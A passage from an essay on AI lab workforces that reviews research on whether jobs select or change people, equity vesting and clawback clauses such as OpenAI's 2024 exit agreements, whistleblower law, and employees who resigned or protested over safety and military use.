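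The work concerned guns. In the "immoral" version, workers chose a false statement about gun deaths among American minors, which the researchers later showed to people in the United States. The workers also moved 0.60 francs from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for looser gun laws. A worker could reduce this to 0.40 by giving up 0.20 francs of their own, but the computer workers never did. In the "moral" version, workers chose the true statement and moved 0.40 francs from the NRA to the charity, or 0.60 if they gave up 0.20 of their own.

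Anyone who cared only about results could therefore do as much good, at the same price, in either job. Yet the more scrupulous people offered to do the "immoral" work 79.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the less scrupulous, and asked for higher wages when they did. They got such work in 44% of rounds, compared with 65% for the less scrupulous. In the "moral" version, the two groups did not differ significantly. One participant quit because of the "immoral" work, giving up substantial earnings despite knowing that this would not change the final donations.

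Most scrupulous people were still willing to take the bad job at some wage. But enough of them held back to raise its wage to 0.95 francs in the last five rounds, about 59% above the wage for the "moral" job. They did not accept less pay to do the "moral" job, so they seem to have cared more about avoiding harm than about doing good.

Schneider and colleagues had expected workers in the "immoral" job to behave worse once hired, because the job attracted less scrupulous people. Instead, these workers paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while workers in the "moral" job paid to increase the benefit only 17% of the time. The researchers tentatively suggest three explanations. Workers in the "immoral" job earned more, so they could better afford to pay. They may also have wanted to make up for taking the job, which psychologists call moral cleansing. Workers in the "moral" job may have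 felt they had already done their share. Income probably explains part of the gap, since adjusting for wages cut it from 17 points to 10, which was no longer statistically significant.

This is mixed evidence for the argument that people can have influence from inside. People in a harmful job did reduce the harm when given the chance, even though the job had attracted people with fewer scruples. But across both versions of the experiment, more scrupulous workers took the costly step 40% of the time and less scrupulous ones only 16%, so the people most likely to help were those who tended to avoid the job. Reducing the harm also cost little, was certain to work and was hidden from the other participants, and a lab employee who argues for a delay can't count on any of these conditions.

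The researchers also had more freedom to choose among analyses in the first experiment than in the second. According to the registry entry by Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020), they registered the first experiment three years after running it. They registered their hypotheses for the second in advance, which makes the finding about who stayed away more credible, but they came up with their explanations for the surprising generosity afterwards.

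### Does a bank change its staff?

Banking offers a test of the other possibility, that a workplace changes the people who work there. Michel Maréchal, an economist at the University of Zurich, said in Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* that the key question was whether banks make people dishonest or dishonest people choose banks. Comparing bankers with other professionals cannot answer this question, because the two groups may have differed before they started work.

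Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly asked half of them about their jobs and the rest about matters such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with each winning toss worth about $20. The group asked about television reported 51.6% wins, close to the 50% that honest people would average, while the group asked about their jobs reported 58.2%. Because the groups were assigned at random, selection cannot explain the difference.

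Questions about their jobs had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries. Cohn and colleagues also asked 222 students about banking, to test whether merely thinking about money made people cheat, and again found no significant effect. They concluded that the prevailing culture in banking weakens honesty, but warned in a summary for the University of Zurich that this did not show that bankers are generally dishonest or that the whole industry has such a culture.

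Other researchers disputed whether the coin-toss results showed a bad culture in banking. Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, suggested that the questions about work might have brought other things to mind, such as stereotypes about bankers. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, thought that the bankers might have been acting as their profession requires, which an experiment like this cannot distinguish from a bad culture. In either case, thinking about work changed what people did. But the experiment measured a change over a few minutes, so it provides little evidence about whether ten years at a bank make someone less honest at home.

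#### The result elsewhere

*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) ran the same test at two commercial banks. The table shows the share of tosses that bankers reported as wins.

| Bankers | Number of people | After questions about leisure | After questions about work | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% | 0.37 |
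| Asia Pacific bank | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% | 0.06 |
| Middle Eastern bank | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% | 0.11 |

Neither new result is statistically significant. The margin of error at the Asia Pacific bank is about three points, which rules out an effect there as large as the original one. When the researchers pooled all the bankers, including 80 from a follow-up to the first study, they found a small effect (d = 0.13), but it depends on the original data and is not significant in the two new banks alone.

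The replication had its own selection problem. Rahwan and her co-authors approached 27 financial institutions, many of which worried about bad publicity, and only two took part. In her thesis, *Dishonesty*, Rahwan (2022) reasons that those two probably had a sound culture. She also calculates that the original study was too small to detect its effect reliably. The safest reading is that thinking about work made people at one bank less honest, and that the usual effect in banking is much smaller or absent.

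#### Who chooses finance

To test selection directly, researchers have to measure people before they start work. For *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (2020), Gill, Heinz and colleagues had 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt play a game in 2013. In the game, one person sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return. More than six years later, the researchers traced 86% of the students. Those whose first permanent job was in finance had returned about 30% less as students than those who went elsewhere.

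The finance industry's hiring did not filter out untrustworthy applicants. Among the third of students who had been keenest on finance, those who got jobs there had returned about half as much money in a trust game as those who ended up in other industries. The comparison involves fewer than 90 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it gives companies no reason to rely on interviews to find people of good character.

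The Frankfurt students were already less trustworthy before they entered finance, but the bankers in the Zurich study were honest unless reminded of their jobs. Both findings can be true, because the studies looked at different people and returning a stranger's money takes generosity as well as honesty. The evidence that less trustworthy people go into finance is somewhat firmer than the evidence that banks corrupt their staff.

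### Who joins and leaves AI labs

Researchers can see where AI engineers move more easily than why they move. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost eleven times as likely in the case of Google DeepMind. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired between 2021 and early 2023 for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

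This pattern would fit a workforce that prefers the lab with the more careful reputation, but also one that prefers the lab with the best prospects. SignalFire attributed part of the flow to Anthropic being the "hot new startup". Company size may also matter if the ratios compare numbers of people. If one lab has 3,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each switch to the other, 60 people move one way and 10 the other, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch.

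More recent figures from the data firm Zeki, published in Fortune (2026), cover research and advanced engineering staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A high ratio can result from fast growth. Two labs of 1,000 people that each lose 50 in a year have the same departure rate, but if one hires 1,100 and the other 100, their ratios are 22 and 2. In a lab growing as fast as the first, hiring will change the mix of staff far more than resignations will.

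These figures don't separate safety researchers from other engineers, measure anyone's views on risk, or show whether safety-minded people accept less pay. Employees who stayed at Anthropic did not necessarily give up money for its mission. TechRepublic noted that Amodei would not match the enormous salaries Meta was offering, but Anthropic's value has risen about twentyfold since its 2025 staff share sale, so staying may have been an excellent financial decision.

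The clearest examples of people accepting less are those who could work at a frontier lab but choose a nonprofit. They mostly give up equity, and with it the chance of a fortune. They can usually still live comfortably. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, compared salaries at such organisations and found their staff highly paid, though unevenly.

Safety-minded people have both joined the labs and avoided them. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers surveyed seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Because it was not a survey of lab staff, it cannot show whether people who join the labs think differently. The July letter from lab employees on pacing AI shows that many of them are concerned too, but the signatures do not show what share of staff agree,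 and the signers gave up much less than they would have by resigning.

Schneider and colleagues' model assumes that everyone agrees how immoral a job is and that people differ only in how much they mind. This assumption also fails for AI labs. Two equally scrupulous engineers may make opposite choices about joining a lab because one engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.1%. A lab could then fill up with honest, conscientious people who happen to think the danger is small, and an interview that tests character would not detect the problem.

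### How to tell selection from change

Two anonymous surveys of a lab, two years apart, could show that its staff had become less cautious, but not why. Researchers would have to follow individuals to find out. The invented figures below show how many people at a lab would delay a launch over a serious safety doubt, as the lab grows from 1,000 people to 2,000.

| Group | People | Would delay, when first asked | Would delay, at the second survey |
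|---|---|---|---|
| Left between the surveys | 200 | 80% | not at the lab |
| Stayed throughout | 800 | 55% | 45% |
| Joined between the surveys | 1,200 | 40% | 40% |

The share of staff who would delay falls from 60% to 42%. If nobody had changed their mind, it would still have fallen to 46%, because cautious people left and less cautious ones joined. Selection therefore accounts for 14 points of the drop, and changes of mind among those who stayed account for the other 4.

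Even those 4 points might not result from working at the lab. New evidence that models are safer could have reassured everyone in the field. A fair comparison would follow similar people who never worked there, ideally applicants the lab narrowly rejected. If they became less cautious by the same amount, the workplace was not responsible. Researchers would need to study conduct as well as stated values, for instance by asking staff to judge realistic test results.

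The first measurement has to come before people have a reason to slant their answers, so records of Anthropic's culture interviews would make a poor baseline. An independent survey of students or trainees, years before they apply, would work better, as it did in Frankfurt. Labs would still have to give researchers access afterwards, and those with the least to hide might be the most willing.

How a lab should respond depends on whether the work changes people or selects them. If the lab in the table had kept its existing staff from becoming less cautious, 46% of its people would delay a launch, rather than 42%. If it had instead hired newcomers as cautious as its original staff, the share would be 54%. But if the workplace then lowered everyone's caution by ten points over the next two years, the share would fall to 44% even if nobody joined or left.

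Outsiders who persuade cautious researchers to avoid a lab may slow it down and force it to pay more for staff, but they also leave it with fewer employees who would object to a dangerous launch. Which effect matters more depends on how hard those researchers are to replace and whether they would stay cautious once they worked there.

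## Equity, vesting schedules and the cost of speaking up

Even if a lab recruits cautious people and doesn't try to change their views, equity can make it expensive for them to act on those views. Employees who leave lose their unvested shares, and their vested shares lose value if a complaint damages the company. A company can also include a clawback clause in its contracts that lets it take vested shares from former employees who criticise it.

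### What leaving costs

Suppose a lab grants an engineer $4.8 million in shares, vesting evenly over 48 months with a one-year cliff. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual start-up arrangement, in which the first 25% vests after a year. Under that arrangement, she gets nothing for 11 months, $1.2 million at month 12, and another $100,000 every month after that.

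| Leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits | Forfeits if the share price has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | nothing | $4.8 million | $14.4 million |
| 12 months | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | $10.8 million |
| 24 months | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $7.2 million |
| 36 months | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |

These figures overstate her loss, because the unvested shares are pay for work she would no longer have to do. If the share price has not moved and another company offers her the same grant, she can leave at month 24 and earn the same $2.4 million there over the next two years. If the price has tripled, her current shares vest at $300,000 a month, while a new grant of $4.8 million would vest at $100,000 a month. Over two years she would give up $7.2 million and gain $2.4 million, so the move would cost her $4.8 million. If she left the industry for a job without equity,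 she would lose the whole $7.2 million. A rising share price therefore gives employees a much stronger financial reason to stay than the vesting schedule does by itself.

By contrast, the one-year cliff gives an engineer who finds a problem at month 11 a strong reason to wait a few weeks before reporting it, because one more month of work brings $1.2 million in equity. The delay does little harm unless the launch is only days away, when it can do a lot.

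Unvested equity can also discourage people from objecting while they stay in the job. If the engineer thinks that blocking a launch carries a 10% chance of dismissal, and the share price has tripled by month 24, objecting then costs her $720,000 on average, not counting pay from a new job.

Suppose an employee leaves at month 24 and keeps $7.2 million in vested shares. If she criticises the company in public and the share price falls by 1%, she loses $72,000. Under a clawback clause, she could lose all $7.2 million, even if nobody believed her and the share price didn't move.

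### Chief executives and their vesting dates

Nobody has published a study of vesting and safety decisions at AI labs, but economists have studied how vesting affects chief executives' decisions at other companies. A correlation between selling shares and cutting spending would not show that one causes the other, because an executive who sees poor prospects might do both.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, avoided this problem by looking at how much of a chief executive's equity was due to vest in a given quarter. The company had usually fixed the vesting date several years earlier, so the date is unlikely to depend on its current investment opportunities. If investment still falls when a lot of equity vests, the vesting probably contributes to the fall.

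Edmans and colleagues found that when the amount of equity vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in research spending and net capital spending was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the company's total assets, or 11% of what the average company invested. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that is about $20 million less investment a year. Chief executives also tended to issue optimistic earnings guidance in the same quarters, and analysts raised their forecasts. This is what one would expect if chief executives wanted a high share price when they could sell.

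Other versions of the study measured the pressure differently and got similar results. One used vesting dates to predict how many shares a chief executive would sell. Edmans and colleagues found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of predicted sales was associated with a fall in research growth of 0.25% of assets, or 4.6% of average research spending. An early version, *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (2013), measured how sensitive the value of vesting shares and options was to the stock price, and found lower research spending in years when that sensitivity was high.

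This is fairly good evidence of causation, though vesting dates are not random. A board might time a grant to vest when a big project is due to finish, in which case spending would have dropped anyway. Some of the investment that was cut may also have been wasteful.

Safety work at a lab resembles research spending in that the company pays for it now and gets most of the benefit later, if at all. A chief executive who will soon be able to sell shares may therefore be tempted to trim it. Anthropic's founders have some protection from outside pressure. According to Anthropic's listing documents, a company the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so other investors cannot outvote them on those matters after a bad quarter. But the founders also own shares, and their voting control doesn't remove their own interest in a good share price.

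### Stock options and silence among ordinary staff

Most lab employees don't set budgets as chief executives do, so for them the more relevant question is whether equity makes people keep quiet about what they know. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs of this in accounting fraud. Companies usually misreport their results to push up the share price, so employees with options gain for as long as the misreporting continues.

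Call and colleagues took their cases from a Stanford collection of shareholder lawsuits, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). Posner (2016) reports 784 class actions, while Fortune (2017) reports 663 firms sued over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The researchers compared the stock options these firms gave ordinary staff with those given by similar firms, and with those the same firms gave in years when nobody accused them of misreporting.

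Fortune reported that firms accused of misreporting granted 14% more stock options during the alleged misreporting than firms that faced no such accusation, and that their grants fell by 32% once it stopped. Among the accused firms, those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one (options over roughly 2.4% of the company's shares, compared with 1.4%).

Options may buy employees' silence, but the last comparison could have other explanations. Ambitious, fast-growing companies grant many options and may also be more tempted to exaggerate their results. Companies may grant fewer options after a fraud ends because they have stopped hiring, or because their shares have collapsed and nobody wants the options. In some of the firms without a whistleblower, perhaps only two or three people in the finance department knew about the fraud. In a published discussion of the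 research, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". This correlation is a much weaker basis for a causal claim than the evidence from chief executives' vesting dates.

The true effect could also be larger than estimated, because the sample includes only firms that were sued, where someone had already noticed a problem. If options sometimes keep everyone who knows about a fraud quiet, that fraud may never reach court and would be missing from the sample.

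Even if the effect is real, managers may not have intended it. Call and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with managers wanting to discourage whistleblowing. AI labs give equity to nearly all employees to recruit them, which is enough to explain the practice, but the equity could still keep employees quiet.

Equity isn't necessary for silence either, since the fear of losing an ordinary salary can be enough. Rajgopal told Athens CEO that people at Wells Fargo, the American bank where some 5,300 employees were involved in opening sham accounts, had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing their jobs. Most of those involved were not rich.

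### When long vesting favours caution

Defenders of equity argue that owning shares makes staff want to prevent a disaster. If so, staff who have to hold their shares for longer should be more careful. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out a version of this argument, that executives who own stock should be more willing to report fraud because shareholders do better in the long run if someone stops it early. The paper then cites contrary evidence, including Call and colleagues' results and a 2018 finding by Rose, Brink and Norman that unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing.

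Making executives hold their shares for longer can give them a financial reason to protect safety. Suppose an executive with $10 million in shares could skip a slow safety test. Skipping it raises the share price by 2%, but adds a 1% chance in each of the next four years of an accident that makes the shares worthless. If she can sell after one year, skipping the test leaves her with an expected $10.2 million × 0.99, or about $10.1 million, so she skips it. If she has to hold for four years, skipping leaves her with an expected $10.2 million × 0.99⁴, or about $9.8 million, so she runs the test. The longer holding period alone changes her decision, because it exposes her shares to all four years of accident risk.

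The results on chief executives suggest the same thing. If companies invest less when their chief executives' shares are about to vest, delaying vesting should relieve the pressure, at least for a while.

A long holding period doesn't help when the gain from haste is large, which is the case that people worried about a race fear most. If skipping the test lets the company beat a rival to market and raises the share price by 30%, her expected wealth even after four years is about $12.5 million, so she skips it.

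The accident also has to happen while employees still hold their shares. If a model gives useful advice to someone who builds a weapon six years later, the employees who approved the model may have sold all their shares by then, and people might never trace the weapon back to the model.

Options can make a gamble more attractive to employees than shares do. Suppose a share costs $83 and the company takes a gamble that is equally likely to move the price to $123 or $43. The average is still $83, so a shareholder who cares only about averages neither gains nor loses. An employee with an option to buy at $83 gains $40 if the gamble succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so the gamble is worth $20 to her on average. This effect matters a lot for options granted near the current price, but hardly at all for Anthropic's older options, whose exercise prices are so low that the holder bears nearly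 all of a fall.

Using long vesting to make employees careful can also discourage them from speaking up. It gives them a stake in the company's future by delaying when they can sell their shares, but they lose unvested shares if they leave. The stake might encourage an engineer to report a flaw that threatens the company, while the potential loss discourages her from resigning over it or annoying a manager who could fire her. Shares that vested immediately but could not be sold for four years would give her the same stake without the risk of losing them, though they would still give her a reason to avoid bad publicity for her employer.

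### The OpenAI exit agreements

In those examples, the employee owns her vested shares and only their value is uncertain. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had been threatening to take vested shares away.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company who had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman, left on a Tuesday that month, as did Leike. Leike gave his reasons publicly that Friday. The same day, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which offered an explanation of why so few other departing employees had spoken out. According to the report, OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which in many cases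 was probably worth millions of dollars.

Technology companies routinely ask departing employees to protect trade secrets, and some pay them extra for promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI asked departing employees to make that promise to keep shares they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

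Altman replied on the Saturday that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign the exit papers. He confirmed that the papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, said it should never have been there, and promised to remove it. He said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, because he had not known about the clause and should have.

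#### What the documents contained

The following Wednesday, Piper published a second report for Vox, based on leaked company documents. She reported that termination papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units (OpenAI's name for its equity). In two cases Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer for a long and complex contract.

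Most people gave in and signed. When one former employee declined and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it, according to passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. This was nearly as serious, because OpenAI is a private company and staff can turn their shares into cash only when it arranges or allows a sale.

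Reporting also cast doubt on Altman's claim that he had not known. Business Insider reported that on 10 April 2023 he had signed incorporation documents giving the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity very wide power over former employees' shares. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know, and noted that other senior executives had signed similar agreements. His signature doesn't prove that he read every clause or knew how the staff who handled departures were using them. But as the chief executive who signed the documents, he is responsible for those powers either way, and he more or less accepted that in his apology.

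OpenAI then said it was updating its exit papers and releasing former employees from the harshest obligations. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, also acknowledged the clause in a leaked message to staff.

#### How much the threat mattered

By Altman's account, OpenAI never carried out the threat, and a court might have refused to enforce it, but that probably weakened the threat less than one would expect. Suppose a former employee with $5 million in vested equity thought there was only a 5% chance that the company would take the equity and win in court. Speaking out would still cost $250,000 on average, plus legal fees. Many people would sign to avoid a smaller loss than that, especially if they had nothing urgent to say.

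At least one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign the agreement, but the episode is otherwise poor evidence about how many employees were hiding safety concerns. Most of those who signed may have had no such concerns, or may have considered the agreement a formality. The ban on mentioning the agreement also makes the number impossible to judge in retrospect. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from a silenced one, so the silence of former employees was very weak evidence that safety at OpenAI was good.

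A researcher could also have stayed silent without any change in their moral views. They could still believe that the public ought to hear about a danger, but decide that telling them was not worth losing several million dollars.

### Vesting and share sales since then

OpenAI has since made its equity terms more generous to new staff. In April 2025 it cut its vesting cliff from the industry's usual 12 months to six, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI dropped the remaining six months in December 2025.

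*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the change should encourage new employees to take risks, because they would no longer need to worry about being let go before their first shares vested. She was presumably thinking more of ambitious projects than of safety objections, and competition for researchers seems to have been the main reason for the change. But the change should encourage objections in much the same way. Under the schedule in the example, an engineer fired in her fifth month now leaves with $500,000 in shares instead of nothing. If she were fired in month 24, the change would make no difference, because she would have passed the cliff long before.

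Staff have also had more chances to sell.

| OpenAI staff share sale | Value of shares sold | Valuation of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.5 billion | not given |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion |

These figures come from *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in the earlier sales, but in August OpenAI bought shares itself, from current and former employees. Two months earlier, Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) put the amount that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out at $14 billion.

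Selling shares should leave employees freer to speak, because an engineer who has sold half of her vested shares loses half as much if her criticism hurts the price. But some Anthropic staff kept their shares in the 2026 sale, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing, and most of them have gained a lot by waiting.

As long as a company is private, it also decides when its shares can be sold and on what terms, which is why OpenAI's 2024 threat to block sales was serious. Including former employees in the August buyback is a good sign, but the company chose to do so and could decide differently next time.

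#### Shares for charity

OpenAI also controls when staff can give shares away. It let them donate equity in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. After the $1.5 billion sale to SoftBank, it told staff to expect another chance soon, then put the plan on hold indefinitely. During 2025 employees increasingly complained about this in Slack messages and company meetings. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reported that the company reopened donations in November 2025, about 18 months after staff first heard that a round was coming. Some employees had received six-figure grants in 2019 that were by then worth millions.

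Donating equity would have helped those who wanted to reduce their personal stake without getting richer, but they couldn't donate until the company opened a round. The complaints in open meetings are mildly reassuring, since they show that people with a lot of equity were willing to criticise management directly, although about money and not about a launch.

#### After Anthropic's listing

A company loses much of this control once it is listed on the stock market and the lock-up ends. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering both share sales in the offering and an unusually long lock-up. Anthropic eventually chose to release shares from the lock-up in stages.

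MarketWatch found in the prospectus that current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that the 10% limit applied to the group's combined locked-up holdings. After the releases between December and February, further batches are released roughly every two weeks following each earnings report, until none are left.

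A former employee with serious criticisms and $10 million in locked-up shares has a financial reason to keep quiet until spring. By late 2027, that reason should be mostly gone for anyone who chooses to sell.

The listing also makes it harder for employees to limit their losses before they speak up. US law generally forbids people to trade on important information that other investors don't have. An employee who knows about a hidden danger in a model, serious enough to move the share price, therefore can't sell first and warn the public afterwards. She has to speak while she still holds the shares, or say nothing and keep holding them. She is best protected if she sold her shares before she learned of the danger.

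### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also may not use a contract or policy to stop such a report. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous channel for internal reports.

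The California act protects an employee only if she reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. It doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper. It also doesn't cover a product engineer who happens to find a flaw in someone else's model, though older California law protects employees in general who report illegal conduct.

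A clause like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a report that the act covers. It is less clear whether the act would stop a company from asking departing employees for a general promise not to criticise it, if they could still report to the authorities. If a lab fires an evaluator for a protected report, she can sue, and her unvested shares would presumably be a large part of her claim. But if she resigns because nobody listened, she forfeits her unvested shares as usual. No whistleblower law can compensate her for a fall in the value of shares she already owns.

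Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report security flaws in AI systems or dangers to public safety, and employers could not use a contract to make staff give up that protection. It would apply beyond California and would also cover staff who do not work on risk.

Neither measure pays people for coming forward. American law rewards people who expose some kinds of fraud, and this seems to work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers. In industries without such rewards, employees exposed 14%. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards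 may not explain the whole gap.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created similar rewards for reporting breaches of securities law, worth 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who believes that a lab has misled investors about safety could seek such a reward, and the penalties might be large. A reward scheme attached to SB 53 would offer much less. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, while the engineer in the example stands to forfeit $7.2 million.

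## Staff who gave up money or opposed their employer

Some lab employees have spoken out or resigned without any reward, and a few risked most of what they owned. Others lost little by taking a public stand, or later became rich because of it. Judging their resolve fairly requires considering what they could expect to lose when they decided, which may be very different from what they eventually lost.

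### Two people who left money behind

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He quit in April 2024 because he no longer believed that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". By refusing to sign the exit agreement, he risked losing about $2 million of equity, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on the departures that spring, puts that equity at 85% of his family's net worth.

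He may not have lost the money in the end, because OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would not take vested equity from people who declined to sign. But he refused before the agreements became public, when he had good reason to take the threat seriously. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, although he still had to keep its secrets.

Jacob Coxon's loss was more certain. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and he told Mills that staff had to stay for six months before any equity vested. If his grant had matched the $4.8 million one in the earlier example, staying two more months would have brought him $600,000. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised OpenAI in the same post. Leaving with no Anthropic shares also made his warning more believable, since he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

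Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that racing would force it to cut corners. In his resignation post, quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he described Anthropic's staff as well aware of the danger but "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He had decided that this excuse was not good enough.

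Several Anthropic safety researchers then publicly agreed with Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic was about to list its shares, so both could have lost money if investors had been alarmed. But Anthropic's leaders often warn of catastrophe themselves, so agreeing with Coxon was probably safer there than it would have been at most companies.

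Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views and that the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown within days. Few people who resign can expect a similar response. When Leike made a very similar complaint about OpenAI in 2024, 6.1 million people saw it, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, reached about a million when he resigned in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He adds that a post can spread mainly because it is already spreading. An employee who resigns to warn the public therefore accepts a known financial loss for a very uncertain effect.

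### Google's promise about weapons

Unlike most accounts of resignations, the one by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also describes the people who did not do what he asked. His dispute was about military use, not testing or pausing, but it also involved a published promise that had become hard to keep.

In 2018, DeepMind and several of its leaders pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI principles that year also ruled out weapons, but the company removed that prohibition in February 2025. A year later, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Turner wanted Google to refuse.

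In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes collecting about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. He focused on Dean because he judged that Google could ignore the resignations of 100 ordinary research engineers but not those of ten people it would struggle to replace. Turner also used his holidays to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. He took this proposal to a lunch with Dean and later sent it to Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner never heard their verdict.

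Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in April, and Turner quit on 9 June. He had no new job when he wrote *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Nearly all the senior people he had approached declined to act, which led him to conclude that people with strong ethical views do not "reliably" stand firm.

This evidence is valuable because Turner approached people before he knew what they would do. But he chose whom to ask, and could see only part of what they did. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, since a threat from someone so important should have won at least some binding limits in the contract. But Dean might have made the threat and failed. Dean left Google that summer, and Turner acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon deal. Outsiders may never learn whether Dean was belatedly refusing on principle or just changing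 jobs.

The campaign probably had some effect before it failed. Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and they gave up no pay to do so. According to a newspaper report that Turner quotes, the brief made some officials worry that Google might agree to a deal and later back out.

### Other departures in 2026

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over the company's own Pentagon deal (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years because of its plans for advertising. She feared the company could use what people had told ChatGPT about their health and relationships to manipulate them. Sharma's resignation letter is harder to interpret because it did not say why he was leaving. It warned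 of a world "in peril" and described how hard it was to let values govern actions (CNN, 2026).

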